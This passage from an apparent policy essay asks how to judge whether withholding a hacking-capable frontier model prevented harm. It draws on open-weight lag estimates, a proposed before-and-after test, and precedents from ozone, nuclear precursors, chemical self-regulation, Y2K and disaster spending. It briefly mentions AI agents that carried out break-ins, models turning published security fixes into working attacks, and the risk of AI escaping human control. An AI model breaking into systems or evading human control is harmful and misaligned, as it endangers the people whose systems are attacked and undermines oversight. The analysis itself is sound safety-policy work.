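How soon the test becomes possible depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Raschka's figure of 93 days is the lag in overall ability on 3 December. It compares Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, with the first publicly available closed model to reach its score. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's developer published the weights on 4 November. Laboratories may have reached the same level earlier with private models, so the lag behind a withheld model is probably longer.

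Most estimates of the lag are longer for hacking, which was the reason for restricting Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months in October. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured four to seven months for two recent models, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In the United States, CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as skilled at cyber tasks as a closed model from February. If Epoch AI's figure applied to Mythos Preview, a downloadable equivalent would have been due in October or November 2026. An average lag may not apply to one unusual model, but the test is probably becoming possible about now.

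The same lag limits how much a hold can be credited with preventing. If a hold ends because someone else has released a model with the same skill, it has only postponed the danger, unless potential targets have become harder to attack in the meantime. By June, Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* was arguing that open-weight progress had overtaken the dispute about Anthropic's restriction. That goes too far, because a few months are valuable if people use them to repair software.

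Those repairs also make the test difficult to read.

| After an equally capable model is free to download | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks rise on repaired and unrepaired systems alike | The danger was real and the hold only delayed it | Attackers improved for other reasons |
| Attacks rise mainly on unrepaired systems | The danger was real and the extra time helped | Owners who made repairs were better defended anyway |
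| Attacks do not rise | The danger was exaggerated | The repairs protected nearly everyone, or attackers have not yet learned to use the model |

The third row is the most troublesome. When Microsoft or Apple fixes a flaw, the update also protects hospitals that had no access to the withheld model, so a very successful decision to withhold it could look exactly like a needless one.

Publishing a security fix can help attackers until users receive it. In October, Epoch AI reported an experiment with Firefox security fixes that developers had published but not yet delivered to users. Its researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn the fixes into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. A rise in attacks might therefore come partly from the fixes.

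Developers also decide when the test starts. In August, Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it strengthened its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It then published them. A fixed date helps researchers compare attacks before and after. But a public warning gives defenders time to prepare, and attackers may need months to make good use of a new model, so a count of attacks from the first few weeks could overstate or understate the effect of the release.

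Researchers can get around some of these problems if a consortium saves copies of the operating systems, browsers and hospital programs in use on the day it holds back a model. When an equally capable open-weight model appears, outside testers could run it against both the saved copies and the current versions on an isolated network. If the model breaks into few of the old versions, the consortium probably overstated the danger. If it breaks into most of the old versions but few of the current ones, the danger was real and the repairs worked. The testers would still have to estimate how many of those attacks anyone would have carried out.

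## How other fields have judged prevention

People in other fields have also had to judge prevention without being able to rerun history. Atmospheric scientists have perhaps done it best, because they could calculate what would have happened.

### The ozone layer without a treaty

Refrigerators and spray cans once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that these gases destroy the upper-atmosphere ozone that shields life from ultraviolet radiation. Governments agreed to cut CFC production under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and they later ended almost all of it.

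Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, simulated a world without those limits. They used a model of the atmosphere's chemistry, circulation and absorption of radiation, and assumed that production of ozone-depleting chemicals would grow by 3% a year. In the simulation, 17% of the ozone present in 1980 was gone by 2020, and 67% by 2065. Heavy losses over the poles, which are seasonal today, lasted all year. By 2060, summer levels of the radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes.

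The result is credible mainly because the chemistry is known independently of the simulation. Scientists had measured the reactions in laboratories and observed the same destruction over Antarctica. CFCs also react with sunlight and ozone in the same way whether or not governments sign a treaty. Co-author Richard Stolarski acknowledged that the exact figures are less certain. He was surprised when the model showed ozone over the tropics suddenly collapsing in the 2050s.

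The simulation's weakest part is its 3% growth rate, which is an economic assumption. Some companies might have switched to substitutes without the treaty, and the United States had already banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. The simulation therefore shows what continued production would have done, but not how much of that production the treaty prevented.

Scientists can also check compliance without trusting the producers, because they can measure CFCs in the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, although countries had reported almost no production. Researchers later traced much of the increase to eastern China.

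### Near-accidents at nuclear plants

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects its members' plants and keeps its reports confidential. INPO is one of the closest precedents for SAFA. The political scientist Joseph Rees judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, list conditions that helped. INPO had few members, government regulation limited competition between them, and a federal agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), could punish a company that ignored INPO. INPO twice gave the NRC its assessment of a plant. The NRC then inspected the plant itself, and in one case ordered a shutdown. SAFA would also have few members, but they compete fiercely, and no regulator could punish a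 company that ignored SAFA.

Serious accidents are too rare to test Rees's judgement by counting them. The NRC therefore tracks precursors, events that could have led to severe core damage if more had gone wrong. Its staff start from what failed and calculate the probability that further failures would have led to core damage. For example, a plant might lose outside power while one of its two backup generators is broken. If the other generator fails one time in 100, and operators then fail to restore cooling in time one time in 20, the probability of core damage was 1 in 2,000. The NRC counts an event as a precursor if the probability is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

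Accident precursors provide useful data where there are very few accidents to study. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* covers 63,005 events and conditions between 1969 and 2005. The probability of core damage exceeded 1 in a million for 262 of them, 1 in 1,000 for 26 and 1 in 10 for three. Hunter's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) states that plants filed 165 event reports in 2024, of which 24 needed analysis as potential precursors. Both numbers were close to historical lows.

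A precursor is counted only if somebody finds it. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio were repairing cracked nozzles when they discovered that acid had eaten a deep cavity into the reactor vessel's steel lid. The NRC's own staff do the counting, and the agency has an interest in the total because one of its performance goals is to have no more than one significant precursor a year (NRC, 1999). But outsiders can look up each precursor in a public database, as NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* explains.

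Precursors measure how close plants came to an accident, but they do not show who made the plants safer. INPO and stricter federal oversight arrived at about the same time, and every American operator joined INPO, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members.

### Chemical companies inside and outside the programme

Researchers did have a comparison group in the chemical industry. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and public opinion turned against the whole industry. In 1989 the main American trade association launched Responsible Care, a set of codes with more than 100 management practices, and made it a condition of membership. The codes set no targets for emissions. Companies assessed their own progress, and the association had expelled no company for falling short. One of the association's board members described the approach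 as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

Since 1987, federal law has required American factories to report their emissions of toxic chemicals. King and Lenox used the 1987–1996 reports from 3,606 chemical facilities, about a third of which belonged to members. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and estimated how much a facility of a given size and type would normally emit. They then measured how far each facility was above or below that estimate, averaged the results for each company, and compared how quickly members and non-members improved.

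Members were dirtier than similar companies to begin with, and they improved more slowly. When King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies, the gap in the rate of improvement was no longer statistically significant, so they were cautious about concluding that the programme did harm. But they found no sign that it had made members improve faster.

The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half, so without a comparison group the programme would have looked like a success. Non-members reduced their emissions faster after 1990 than before, while members continued at their earlier pace. One explanation King and Lenox offer is that the programme directed public pressure towards non-members. If so, the programme also affected the comparison group.

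They also suggest why an industry might protect its reputation instead of preventing harm. Fishermen who overfish reduce their own catch, but pollution hurts a chemical company mainly by damaging its reputation, which a trade association can protect by changing public opinion without cutting emissions. SAFA's founders would face a similar temptation, since an attack that used a released model would hurt them mainly through public anger, lawsuits and new laws.

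Responsible Care later changed. In The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative replied that the industry had replaced the old codes with a modernised management system and a mandatory security programme that included third-party verification. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* presents King's later view that successful programmes rely on outside pressure and impartial checks. It also cites a federal report crediting King and Lenox's research with helping to improve Responsible Care.

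Later research found more mixed results. In 2013 the economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found that members' plants polluted about 16% more than comparable plants outside the programme, but that the programme reduced accidents. A consortium could likewise handle one danger well and another badly, so a single measure of its success could mislead.

### The year 2000 problem

Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so they could not tell 2000 from 1900. Organisations around the world spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and little went wrong on 1 January 2000. People who had urged the repairs took this as proof that the repairs had worked, and sceptics that the danger had been exaggerated. Either could have been right, because both explanations predict few failures, and a year without an AI catastrophe proves little for the same reason.

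Sceptics' one good argument was that Italy and South Korea spent much less than the United States or Britain on preparing for the Y2K bug and also had few serious failures. The economist John Quiggin used comparisons of this kind in 2005 to argue that much of the spending had been unnecessary.

The comparison is weakened by the fact that countries that spent little still benefited from repairs made elsewhere. A software company that had fixed a program for its American customers could send the same update to Italy. Some countries also depended less on computers. The comparison is therefore decent evidence that the last billions spent achieved little, but not that the earlier spending was unnecessary.

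Engineers could also set the clock forward on an isolated copy of an unrepaired program and watch what happened. Such tests showed that particular programs would fail, but not whether failures would spread between banks or power companies, or how quickly staff would have fixed them.

Some failures were also easy to miss. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong Down's syndrome screening results. Staff did not discover the error until months after the new year.

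### What a dollar of preparation saves

Floods and storms are common enough for researchers to estimate the value of prevention directly. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) found that American voters reward the president's party for relief after a disaster, but that preparation before one has no detectable effect on votes. They compared changes within each county over time, using election results from 1988 to 2004 and records of disaster damage and federal spending. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.8 percentage points for the president's party.

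Preparedness spending had a large effect on damage, however. A 1% rise in spending, about $6.7 million, was associated with about $49.4 million less damage over one election cycle. Each dollar spent therefore saved roughly $7, or about $15 when Healy and Malhotra include later years. The estimate is uncertain, as its standard error implies a 95% range of about $1.60 to $13 for the single cycle. It is also an average for past projects, and the next project might save less.

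A family whose house stays dry cannot tell whether a flood barrier was the reason. Researchers could estimate how much damage preparation prevented because they could compare thousands of counties that had prepared to different degrees, and because almost every county had at least one damaging event in any three-year period.

Healy and Malhotra mention that voters may ignore disaster preparation because they cannot see the harm it prevents. Their data fit another explanation better, since voters rewarded relief only when it came as direct payments to individuals and not when it paid for shared needs such as clearing debris.

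Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) argue in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* that voters do care about prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69% would put prevention ahead of relief and 20% would do the reverse. They also asked people about hypothetical governors who raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for one or the other. Spending on prevention increased support for the governors about three times as much as spending on relief did. The sample was not random, but voters also approved nine of 11 disaster prevention proposals that state legislatures put on the ballot.

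The two findings are compatible if voters value prevention but seldom hear about it. But publicity may not always be enough. *Voter Responses to Climate Adaptation in High-Risk Communities* found no overall reward for incumbents when California stopped insurers from dropping homeowners in wildfire-prone areas. A consortium that prevented attacks might also get little credit, which could tempt it to spend more on visible responses to incidents than on testing.

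### Four conditions, applied to frontier releases

Four things helped people judge prevention in these cases: a good causal model, frequent small failures, a comparison group, and measurement by someone other than the body being judged.

| | Causal model | Frequent small failures | Comparison group | Outside measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Strong for the chemistry | Seasonal ozone loss over Antarctica | None | Scientists measure the air |
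| Nuclear power | Good for known types of failure | Hundreds of precursors | None; every operator joined INPO | The NRC measures INPO's members |
| Chemicals | Weak | Emissions every year | Non-members | Researchers use reports that the law requires |
| Year 2000 problem | Good for single programs, weak for how failures spread | Few | Weak; low spenders received others' repairs | Patchy |
| Natural disasters | Weak | Damage in most counties | Counties with less preparation | Researchers use public records |
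| **Frontier AI releases** | **Partly met for hacking, absent for loss of human control** | **Partly met** | **Absent** | **Partly met** |

No field had all four. The ozone scientists relied on a causal model because they had no second atmosphere to observe. King and Lenox used a comparison group, since they had no detailed model of how management codes affect emissions. Frontier AI has only a partial causal model and no comparison group, so the closest case is the year 2000 problem.

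Among AI risks, researchers have the best causal model for hacking. Testers can watch an AI model break into a copy of a hospital's system, then repair the flaw and see whether the attack still works. They know much less about how many people would attempt such an attack. Attackers also change their plans when a developer restricts a model, whereas a treaty does not change how CFCs destroy ozone. Researchers lack even a reliable test for the risk of AI systems escaping human control.

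Small AI failures happen often enough to be counted, since developers have already reported break-ins by their own agents. The NRC's staff can estimate how likely a reactor incident was to lead to catastrophe, but there is no agreed method for doing this with AI incidents. A consortium could start by publishing, for each incident, what else would have had to go wrong to cause a catastrophe and how likely that was. Its estimates would go out of date faster than the NRC's, because reactors change slowly and a new AI model can fail in ways that no earlier one did.

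A comparison group is hard to find because a consortium prevents more attacks if every developer joins, which leaves no outsiders to compare. Published weights also reach every country at once, so no country can serve as a comparison group. Researchers who wait for an equally capable open-weight model can only compare attacks before and after its release.

A consortium could create a fair comparison for early access. If more organisations qualified than it could admit at first, it could choose the first group by lottery, then compare how often attackers got into the systems of the early and later groups. Comparing Anthropic's partners with other organisations would not be a fair test, because the company chose its partners. Even a lottery would understate the benefit if the first group's repairs also protected the second, as happened with the year 2000 problem. It would also test only the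 value of early access, not whether keeping the model from the public had prevented a catastrophe.

Outsiders do measure AI companies, but the companies mostly set the terms. METR sees what Anthropic agrees to show it, and the signatories of the White House accord hire their own auditors. King and Lenox didn't need any company's permission to get their data, because the law required members and non-members to report the same kind of figures. They concluded that self-regulation may need "informed outsiders" who can impose penalties, which METR cannot do.

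Congress could improve this condition sooner than the others by requiring every frontier developer, inside or outside a consortium, to report incidents and test results to CAISI in a common format. An outside party would also have to check the reports, since even the emissions figures King and Lenox used came from the factories.
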